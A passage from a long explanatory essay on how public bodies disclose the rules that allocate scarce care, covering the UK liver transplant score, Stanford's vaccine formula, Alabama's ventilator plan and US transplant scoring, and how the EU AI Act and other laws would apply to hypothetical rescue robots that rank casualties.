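| Aged 65 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |

The score ranks the older patient first, even though the younger one gains far more over a whole lifetime. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose a five-year period because they had data for that period but not for a longer one.

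Researchers later applied the score to patient records from Edinburgh's transplant unit. For patients aged 60 or over, it predicted a median of 263 days of life without a transplant and 1,599 with one. For those aged 25 to 49, the medians were 861 and 1,573 days. The median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures.

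Because nearly everyone's predicted survival with a transplant is about the same, the score mostly measures how soon someone would die without one. That can be a sensible way to rank people if those who can wait will get a liver later. But many of the younger Edinburgh patients would have had to become extremely ill before their score was likely to get them an offer. Some older patients could reach a score that high while still too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant.

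### How outsiders showed the bias

A patient group had described this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In a formal response that Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group warned that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients gained, but the cap was kept.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, learned by accident that the NHS used a score to allocate livers. When she asked how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. With it, she could see how the score treated a case like hers and how heavily it favoured older people, without needing to understand the statistics behind it. The Financial Times published her story in November 2023.

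One liver specialist overstated the problem by telling the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, so the score didn't create the whole gap.

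In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found a stranger fault in the same way. When they added cancer to simulated patients with liver disease, the patients' chance of being offered a liver fell, because the score predicted that a small tumour would roughly double their survival without a transplant. The score is predicted survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one, so a patient with predictions of 1,600 and 400 days would score 1,200. Doubling the 400 days to 800 would cut the score to 800.

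The score used separate statistical models for people with and without cancer, so the absurdity was hard to spot by reading either model alone. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score, and they were 58% more likely than other patients to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022, five months before the researchers' letter appeared in The Lancet, so some of the credit for the correction should go to its own monitoring.

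### A published policy that left out the important numbers

The liver score was never wholly secret. Patients on the list in 2018 were due to get a letter about it, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, an announcement by PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease. The full allocation policy is also public. The version in force from October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, but it doesn't give the weight of each one or mention the five-year limit.

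One of the 16 is whether the patient is in hospital. This has had no effect for patients without cancer since May 2023, when the agency set its value to zero, but the policy still lists it without comment. A careful reader of the policy could therefore be wrong about which facts matter, and could not discover the bias against the young from it.

A government transparency record, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, refers readers to these policies for a full description. It gives the liver model's version as March 2018 and doesn't mention the 2022 update. It lists a risk of "significant adverse effects for some patients", and proposes to reduce it by involving patients and doctors in designing and reviewing the rules. Patients had already been involved in 2015, when their warning led to no changes.

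Some other parts of the policy are exact enough for outsiders to check. Patients with certain less common conditions wait on a separate list, and the computer decides at random which list gets each liver, with a 10% chance for the smaller one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 491 of 4,910 livers went to the smaller list, which is exactly 10%. This doesn't prove that no draw was rigged, but a large departure from the published odds would have been obvious.

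### Ten years from warning to redesign

In April 2025, seven patient groups asked the agency to explain the score's weights and reconsider the five-year limit (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). An official review then drafted recommendations that would address many of their complaints. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's reply that September, the draft said the new scheme shouldn't use age without adjustment and called for an appeals process and a score calculator. The charity was alarmed that some changes already agreed had not been made after more than five years.

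The agency's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and work to implement it would begin (Manas, 2025). One of the two people leading that work is Ian Rowe, whose name is also on the Lancet letter. A critic of the rule may therefore help replace it, but ten years after patients first identified the problem.

The delay was partly excusable, because the score seems to have saved lives. Before 2018, between 10% and 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards, the yearly figure ranged from 6% to 12%. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system did better, but suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally. The agency might reasonably have hesitated to abandon the score, but it could easily have explained the five-year limit to patients.

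Software faults were quicker to fix. In September 2019 an untested change was accidentally added to the liver system along with updates for kidneys and pancreases. The agency removed it after eight days, which didn't require anyone to agree on what was fair.

In a more recent example, British rules placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. After pressure from doctors, families and members of parliament, the agency announced on 2 December 2026 that suitable adult hearts would go to urgent child patients first from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the agency expects a third more child heart transplants as a result. The waiting times were powerful evidence because they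 showed how the rule affected each group, which was not clear from its wording alone. Some adults will presumably wait longer now, and the same figures could show how much longer.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had to correct its rule for allocating COVID-19 vaccines within days. It was about to give staff their first 5,000 doses. Its public plan, Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit*, was to start with those caring for patients in "higher acuity settings", such as intensive care. But the formula used to choose the 5,000 recipients picked only seven residents, the qualified doctors in training who do much of the work at patients' bedsides. Some senior doctors with less exposure to patients came ahead of them, Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports.

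Stanford's resident doctors said the hospital told them that its vaccine formula gave points for the unit where someone worked. Residents move between units, so they had no assigned "location" and scored zero, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The formula had treated a blank in the staff records as if it meant no exposure to the virus. Residents also lost points for being young.

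The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders on Thursday 17 December. Their letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2020), described senior staff who had worked from home since March and were in line for the vaccine. The residents also understood that managers had known of the error since Tuesday and had decided not to revise the list. The next day, about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event celebrating the first vaccinations. A manager told them the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The leaders apologised, dropped the formula and gave residents more doses.

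Earlier publication would probably have prevented this. The plain-language criteria were public and sensible, but the hidden formula contradicted them. Any resident who read that points depended on a fixed location could have told the designers that residents didn't have one. One resident told the university's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, that residents, department chairs and training programme directors had no part in the process (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*).

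The liver score was more open than Stanford's formula but took far longer to correct, so openness can't explain the difference in speed. Stanford's 1,300 residents and fellows worked in the same place, could see at once who was on the list, and could embarrass the hospital in front of cameras. Liver patients were scattered and ill, and each saw only their own wait. Changing a list of names was also much easier than rebuilding a national system. Many of the people a robot leaves behind would be dead, so as a group they would be even less able than the liver patients to push for a correction.

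### Alabama's ventilator plan

Alabama's rule for rationing ventilators in a disaster was public for years before anyone forced the state to withdraw it. The state adopted the rule in 2010 as an annex to its emergency plan. It classed people with severe or profound intellectual disability, or with moderate to severe dementia, as unlikely candidates for a ventilator, regardless of whether they were less likely to survive than other patients with the same lung disease.

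On 24 March 2020, as hospitals prepared for COVID-19, two disability organisations, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, complained to the civil rights office of the US health department about Alabama's 2010 allocation criteria. The state had written new guidelines in February, but the 2010 criteria were still online, and outsiders couldn't tell which set a hospital would follow. On 8 April the office announced a settlement. Alabama had removed the 2010 criteria from its websites and agreed to make clear that they no longer applied. It also agreed not to put similar exclusions, or strict age limits, in future guidelines.

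The complaint succeeded within 15 days, but it was filed ten years after the rule was written, as few people read emergency annexes in ordinary times. Publication still mattered a great deal, because it let the complainants quote the state's own words before hospitals ran out of ventilators. If the criteria had been confidential, a hospital might have followed them that spring without patients' families ever learning the reason for its decisions.

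If a fire service posts its robot's rule on a website, people could ignore it in the same way. The service would do better to send the rule to groups likely to object, such as disability organisations, and ask for a reply before it first uses the robot at a fire.

### Britain's unpublished pandemic papers

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic, in an exercise called Cygnus. Health officials then wrote confidential papers on what to do if a real pandemic overwhelmed hospitals, including options for deciding who would go without treatment.

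During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, used the Freedom of Information Act to seek the Cygnus report and related papers. The government published the report in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a leaked copy. Newspapers did not describe the triage papers until July 2021, when they reported that the plans would have kept some care home residents out of hospital in an extreme pandemic. Health officials had treated the papers as material for discussion, and it remains unclear whether the papers influenced any decision about a patient.

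In spring 2020 officials also drafted a points score, based on age, frailty and other illnesses, for choosing between patients if intensive care beds ran out. They never issued it as national guidance, so hospitals faced the first wave without an official national rule.

Officials need some room to discuss terrible options without seeing every draft in the news, so it is fair to keep early notes private for a while. But that need is a poor reason to withhold a developed plan for years, because care home residents and their families could have objected between 2017 and 2019, when there was time to change it. Secrecy also hurt the officials. Once many care home residents had died, relatives had good reason to wonder whether a hidden rule was responsible, and a denial from the people who had hidden it was unlikely to reassure them.

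### Open scoring in the United States

American transplant rules are far more open. Since 2002, the country has ranked most adults who need a liver by a formula called MELD, which estimates how soon they will die without a transplant. Its original form was:

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine, bilirubin and INR are blood tests of the kidneys, the liver and clotting, and ln is the natural logarithm. A patient with readings of 1.5, 4 and 2 scores 23. Patients can work out their own score with a calculator and their test results, and can see that age isn't in the formula. If a hospital thinks the score understates how urgently a patient needs a liver, it can ask a national review board for a higher one, according to *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* from OPTN, the national network that sets the rules.

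The network also publishes its discussions of rules it is still considering. In March 2023, its liver committee discussed whether to count survival after a transplant. One member said this might shift the aim from saving lives to saving years of life. Another worried that no available model predicted such survival accurately enough, and someone suggested learning from the United Kingdom (OPTN, 2023). By April the committee was discussing how to weight each factor in a new points system, and patients could object before it set the weights. Its chair expected medical urgency to remain a large part of the total (OPTN, 2023).

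Patients, relatives and donors also help design the kidney rules, as Robinson, the rules' historian, told Marketplace. But the last major redesign took a decade, while a much worse system stayed in use. Consultation probably made the new rule better and more acceptable, but also harmed people who needed kidneys during the delay.

The US rules for distributing livers were public, but a 2020 change to them was still disputed. Carollo (2023), an investigative reporter at The Markup, found that after the change, transplants fell sharply in some Southern and Midwestern states with high death rates from liver disease, while New York and California gained. Reporters could connect the change to these shifts because the rule and the transplant figures were public. Publishing the rule and figures didn't settle whether livers should go to the sickest patients nationwide or stay closer to the donor.

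### Gaming a known score

Transplant medicine also has the clearest evidence that people exploit allocation rules. Before 2002, American liver patients moved up the list if they were in intensive care. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle government claims that its hospital had put patients in intensive care to raise their priority. MELD removed that opportunity by relying on blood tests.

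Germany also used MELD, and blood tests didn't stop cheating there. In 2012 investigators found that staff at several transplant centres had submitted false information, including reports of dialysis that never took place. The formula treats anyone on dialysis as having a creatinine level of 4, since their kidneys have failed. For the patient in the earlier example, a false report of dialysis would raise the score from 23 to 33, putting them ahead of many sicker people. The number of deceased donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, and the scandal very probably contributed.

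Doctors can game an allocation rule without lying. In October 2018 the US began giving high priority for heart transplants to patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device threaded into the main artery to help the heart. Hospitals then used the pump much more often for people awaiting transplants. Some of those patients surely needed it, but the timing suggests that doctors were also responding to the priority it brought. This kind of gaming can harm the patient too, because the pump can cause bleeding and strokes.

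These cases are good evidence against rules that reward something a hospital can choose or invent, but weaker evidence against publishing the rules. The scores were gamed by transplant staff, who have to know what counts to submit the right information. Keeping the rule from patients and journalists wouldn't have stopped them, and would have made unusual patterns harder for outsiders to notice. Audits and hard-to-fake measurements protect against gaming better than secrecy does.

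### Secrets that never come to light

The Stanford case and the pandemic papers are weak evidence that hidden rules are usually bad, because people hear about a secret rule mainly when it has upset someone. Suppose hospitals have 100 secret rules, of which 20 are harmful. If ten of the harmful rules and two of the harmless ones become public, five-sixths of the secret rules people know about will be harmful, compared with one-fifth of all secret rules.

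Outsiders can find faults more easily in published rules, so an open system may have a longer list of known errors than a hidden one that is worse. Britain's liver allocation score looks bad partly because researchers could calculate it. Under the earlier regional system, each centre chose which patient received a liver, and nobody could test surgeons' judgement on simulated patients to see whom it favoured.

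A handful of cases therefore can't show how often secrecy causes harm or how many lives publication saves. They are better evidence of what people can do with the information they get. Meredith and the Lancet researchers could expose faults because they could calculate scores, and Alabama's critics could do so because they could read the text. Stanford's residents had neither the formula nor its weights, but they could see who was on the list. After a fire, nobody may be able to tell whom a robot passed over without its log, which could be the only record that it detected someone and went elsewhere.

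## What does the law require to be disclosed?

In the European Union, a fire service that uses software to rank casualties will eventually have to keep the software's logs for at least six months, but it won't have to show them to bereaved families. The duty to keep them comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which bans some systems and places its strictest other duties on those it classes as high-risk. How much residents can learn about a rescue rule depends on whether the system is high-risk and which part of the Act makes it so.

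### Emergency calls, dispatch and triage

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI that classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets priorities for dispatching them, and emergency patient triage systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives examples of what belongs on the list. The draft doesn't bind courts, but it is the best guide so far to how regulators will read the Act.

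In one example, wildfire software that only models how a fire might spread is not high-risk. If it also dispatches crews, or clearly recommends where to send staff, it is high-risk even though people make the final decision. Caltech's planned platform for generating the best response to a wildfire would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe.

The Act also exempts listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of the draft examples, applies this exemption to a tool much like those in the DARPA Triage Challenge. The tool combines data from responders, rescue robots and drones to show a commander where casualties are and details such as their body temperature. The Commission would exempt it because it presents facts without evaluating them for triage.

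RoboScout's map wouldn't qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules, because a red pin is a judgement about need. The same robots might be exempt if their developers replaced the colours with plain dots and pulse readings. But even a plain map can favour some people. For example, drones based in the city centre may find students before older people further out.

A developer can't avoid the rules just by having a medic approve each ranking. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, though it can help show that the software's task is only preparatory. A developer also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between an injury detector and a separate ranking program, because the Commission would assess the two as one system.

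### A robot choosing between rooms

The more persuasive reading of point 5(d) is that it still applies once the robot is inside the building, though none of the draft examples involves a robot choosing between rooms. The Commission suggests that first response services may include organisations that search for, rescue and evacuate people, and its wildfire example covers advice on where to send staff. Advising a crew to search the back bedroom before the kitchen is the same kind of advice on a smaller scale. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, because "dispatch" normally means sending crews to an address.

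The case for classifying the robot as high-risk is stronger if it ranks people by their injuries, because that is patient triage. The end of point 5(d) is clumsily drafted, and read literally it covers AI that *dispatches* triage systems. The Commission's draft repeats this odd reading in a list of five types, but it also treats triage systems themselves as high-risk, which is surely what lawmakers meant.

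The hardest case is a robot that chooses for itself which room to enter next, based on distance and heat, without assessing injuries or advising anyone. A court could decide that point 5(d) doesn't cover it, even though its route would determine whom it found first.

### Medical devices, machines and military systems

A system that judges injuries from a pulse or a camera image may be a medical device. If EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk under the rules for AI in regulated products, which are separate from point 5(d). The Commission's example of emergency-department software under point 5(d) covers only systems that make no clinical assessment or diagnosis. RoboScout infers triage status from vital signs and injuries, so a civilian version sold in Europe would probably fall under the rules for regulated products.

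This matters because the public register and the right to an explanation apply to systems listed in Annex III, and the impact assessment applies to systems that are high-risk because of that list. None of the three applies to a product that is high-risk only as a medical device. It is unclear whether they apply to a triage device that also fits point 5(d). The Commission's draft uses Annex III only when the device route doesn't apply. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides for products that fall under both routes and specifies which assessment their developers must follow. There is a good reason to apply both sets of duties, because the public should not learn less about a system when its medical judgements are more serious.

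The amendment created a similar problem for robots that count as machinery by moving machinery to a part of the Act where most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those will include an equivalent of the duty to give users instructions, but the amendment doesn't require the Commission to copy the register, the impact assessment or the right to an explanation. A manufacturer might argue that none of these three applies to its rescue robot because the robot is high-risk only as a machine.

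The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use GuardianTwin, without registering it, to rank soldiers by how soon they could fight again. If a city fire service used the same software for civilians, the exclusion would no longer apply.

### When the duties begin

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

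A system already on the market before the relevant date has more time to comply. If it is intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. A city that bought a ranking system in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the high-risk duties applied. It is unclear whether retraining the models overnight, as RoboScout's team did, would count as a significant design change.

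The articles on registration and the right to an explanation have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment didn't postpone them. But both depend on the article that determines which listed systems are high-risk and which are exempt, and that article doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A casualty therefore probably can't use the right to an explanation before then.

### Who is told what

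The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, usually its developer, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. For a public fire service using a system under point 5(d), information would reach people like this:

| Who | What they should receive | What they may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Fire service | Instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, risks and human oversight | Source code and trained parameters |
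| Residents | A register entry with those instructions, a short account of how the system works and a summary of the impact assessment | The full assessment, logs and code |
| National regulator | Technical documentation and training data, with source code as a last resort | Little that it needs, if it asks |
| Public equality bodies | Documents they need for their work, through the regulator | Documents outside their remit |
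| Person affected | Notice that the service used AI, and an explanation of the decision | Source code and other people's data |

On paper, the gap between what the fire service and residents can learn is fairly small. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what goes into the register, including the instructions for use. Lawmakers let developers leave the instructions out for certain police and migration systems, but not for those under point 5(d). *Article 49* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the register's non-public section doesn't cover point 5(d) either.

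The European Commission's *Article 13* requires those instructions to state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. They must also give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", so a resident might learn that a drone often misses toddlers. But "when appropriate" leaves the developer some discretion, and the list of required contents doesn't expressly include priority weights.

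The register entry must also include a "basic and concise" description of the system's operating logic. "Ranks casualties by age and chance of survival" might satisfy this without revealing that a child counts as one and a half adults. A fire service could argue that the instructions should state the 1.5 weight, because they are supposed to help it interpret the ranking. It would be safer to use the purchase contract to require the supplier to disclose the weight and let the service publish it.

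If the developer uses the filter, residents learn much less. The developer must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on. But since the amendment, the register no longer has to include a summary of its reasons or a list of the countries where it sold the system, although regulators can still ask for its full assessment. A resident could find out that a casualty map was exempt as "preparatory" but not why the developer thought so.

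### The impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system from Annex III, a public fire service must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. *Article 27*, which includes the 2026 changes, requires the service to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them and how people can complain. The service sends the results to the regulator and puts a summary in the public register.

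This could expose a rule that puts wheelchair users last, if the service notices the problem. The article doesn't require the service to consult disability groups first, although Alabama's ventilator plan and Britain's liver score show how useful their objections can be. It also doesn't require the full assessment to be public. The 2026 amendment lets a service reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work but could encourage the service to treat the question of who gets rescued as a privacy question.

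Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the regulator for documents about a system, and the regulator must obtain them from the developer or the fire service if necessary. A disability charity can't use this power itself and would have to persuade one of these bodies to act.

### What a survivor could ask

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets someone subject to a decision based on a listed system ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harmed their health, safety or rights.

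A woman whom a robot left behind but firefighters later saved would have a good claim. The widow of someone left behind would have a weaker one, because the right belongs to the person subject to the decision and the article doesn't mention relatives. The people with the strongest complaint about a rescue decision may therefore be unable to use this right.

A fire service could also read "main elements" narrowly and reply only that the robot considered injuries, distance and age. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people should learn which data the system used and how it reached the particular outcome. The woman could then check whether the robot had mistaken her for someone older. This is an advocacy group's reading, though, and no court is known to have adopted it.

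### Code that only the regulator sees

A national regulator can get the source code only by making a reasoned request and meeting two conditions, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The regulator must need the code to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must already have tested the system and checked the developer's documents and data, and found this insufficient. It must keep the code confidential.

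Trained parameters can matter more than code. The outside body that certifies a medical device can examine the trained model and its parameters when other checks aren't enough. The device route can therefore give one private certifier the closest view of how the system ranks people, even though it may disclose the least to the public.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* protects trade secrets, expressly including source code, with exceptions from EU trade-secret law that can protect journalists and whistleblowers. Developers may try to stretch this protection, and a post on a University of Oxford (2025) law blog describes trade-secret claims as an obstacle to enforcing the Act. But the article limits what regulators and others applying the Act may reveal. It doesn't prevent a fire service from publishing a weight that it chose itself.

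### Spain's BOSCO judgment

Freedom of information law can require more disclosure than the AI Act. Electricity companies in Spain use BOSCO, a piece of government software, to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, found that BOSCO was turning down some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. Spain's transparency council let Civio have technical documents and test results but not the code, and two lower courts agreed.

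On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It held that people's right to public information extends to programs that help decide their entitlements. Intellectual property and security could be reasons to refuse, but officials had to weigh them against the public interest. The court gave less weight to intellectual property because the program belonged to the state. It also rejected the argument that disclosure would make the program too insecure, partly because outside scrutiny can help find flaws.

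The BOSCO judgment is the strongest legal precedent in Europe for publishing a rescue robot's code, but only Spanish authorities have to follow it. BOSCO applies fixed conditions, such as income and family size, that lawmakers had already published. But a robot's ranking may depend on a company's trained model, where the commercial interest in secrecy is stronger and the code alone wouldn't reveal the rule. If a Spanish fire service wrote its own program with a weight of 1.5 for children, the judgment would make the program very hard to keep secret.

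### Explaining a decision without the formula

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals another way to seek disclosure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency had to explain them concisely and intelligibly, so handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

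An explanation of this kind would suit a rescue decision well. In the two-room example, either of the two people left behind could learn that the robot would have come to their room first if it had estimated their own chance of survival at above 0.5 instead of at 0.4. If the fire service also said that the robot would have come to their room first if one of them had been a child, anyone could work out that it gave children a weight above 1.25.

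The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so an emergency service could argue that it doesn't apply because a medic made the decision. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR also doesn't cover the dead, and a person the robot never detected may have no data to ask about.

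### Registers and published rules

Britain requires central government departments, and many of the public bodies attached to them, to publish a transparency record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. The record for the liver score left out the score's five-year limit, so a record can look complete and still omit the most important number.

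This requirement is government policy, not an act of Parliament. It doesn't bind local fire services, although they can publish records voluntarily. Residents can instead request information under the Freedom of Information Act. A service may refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests and that harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Under this test, a service would find it hard to justify keeping a priority for donors or children secret.

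France comes closest to requiring the disclosure residents would need. Under a 2016 law, public bodies with at least 50 staff must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. A person subject to such a decision can also ask which factors counted in their case and how heavily. If the law applied to a robot, the public body using it would have to reveal the weight of 1.5. But lawmakers were thinking of decisions such as university places and tax bills, and a court might not treat a robot's choice of corridor as an individual decision. Compliance has been patchy even for ordinary cases.

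### The United States

No US federal law specifically requires a fire department to disclose how its software ranks people. Most fire departments are local, while federal policy on government AI covers federal agencies. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires those agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and to assess "high-impact" uses, including AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health or safety. The Department of Homeland Security would have to list a triage robot it used, but not the robot's priority weights. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory.

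Medical device law leads to somewhat more disclosure. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a system that reads a pulse from video would normally need to go through the FDA. The FDA publishes summaries of most devices it clears. These summaries describe the devices' uses and testing but needn't give the formula.

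State and city rules vary widely:

| Place | What the rule requires | What it could reveal about a rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | A public inventory of state agencies' AI systems | That a state agency uses it, and for what |
| New York City | Yearly public reports on city agencies' algorithmic tools | The fire department's purpose in using it and the kind of data involved |
| Texas | Healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment | That AI was involved, as soon as reasonably possible after an emergency |
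| California | State agencies must report high-risk automated systems | Nothing about a city's robot |

These inventories depend on agencies to identify their own systems. In California's first count, state agencies reported no high-risk systems, although the prison service uses software that scores the risk of reoffending. Europe's filter has the same weakness, because developers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt.

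Residents can also request records from a local fire department under state law. But California's public records act doesn't count software developed by a state or local agency as a public record, which is nearly the opposite of the approach taken by Spain's Supreme Court. Public information stored on a computer is still public, so a resident who can't get the ranking program might still get a settings file that gives children a weight of 1.5.

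Idaho law requires much more disclosure for pretrial risk tools, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court. Since 2019, it has required the records and data used to build and test these tools to be open to public inspection. Defendants can also see the calculations behind their own scores, and developers can't use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. The law doesn't cover triage, but a state could adopt similar terms for software that ranks casualties.
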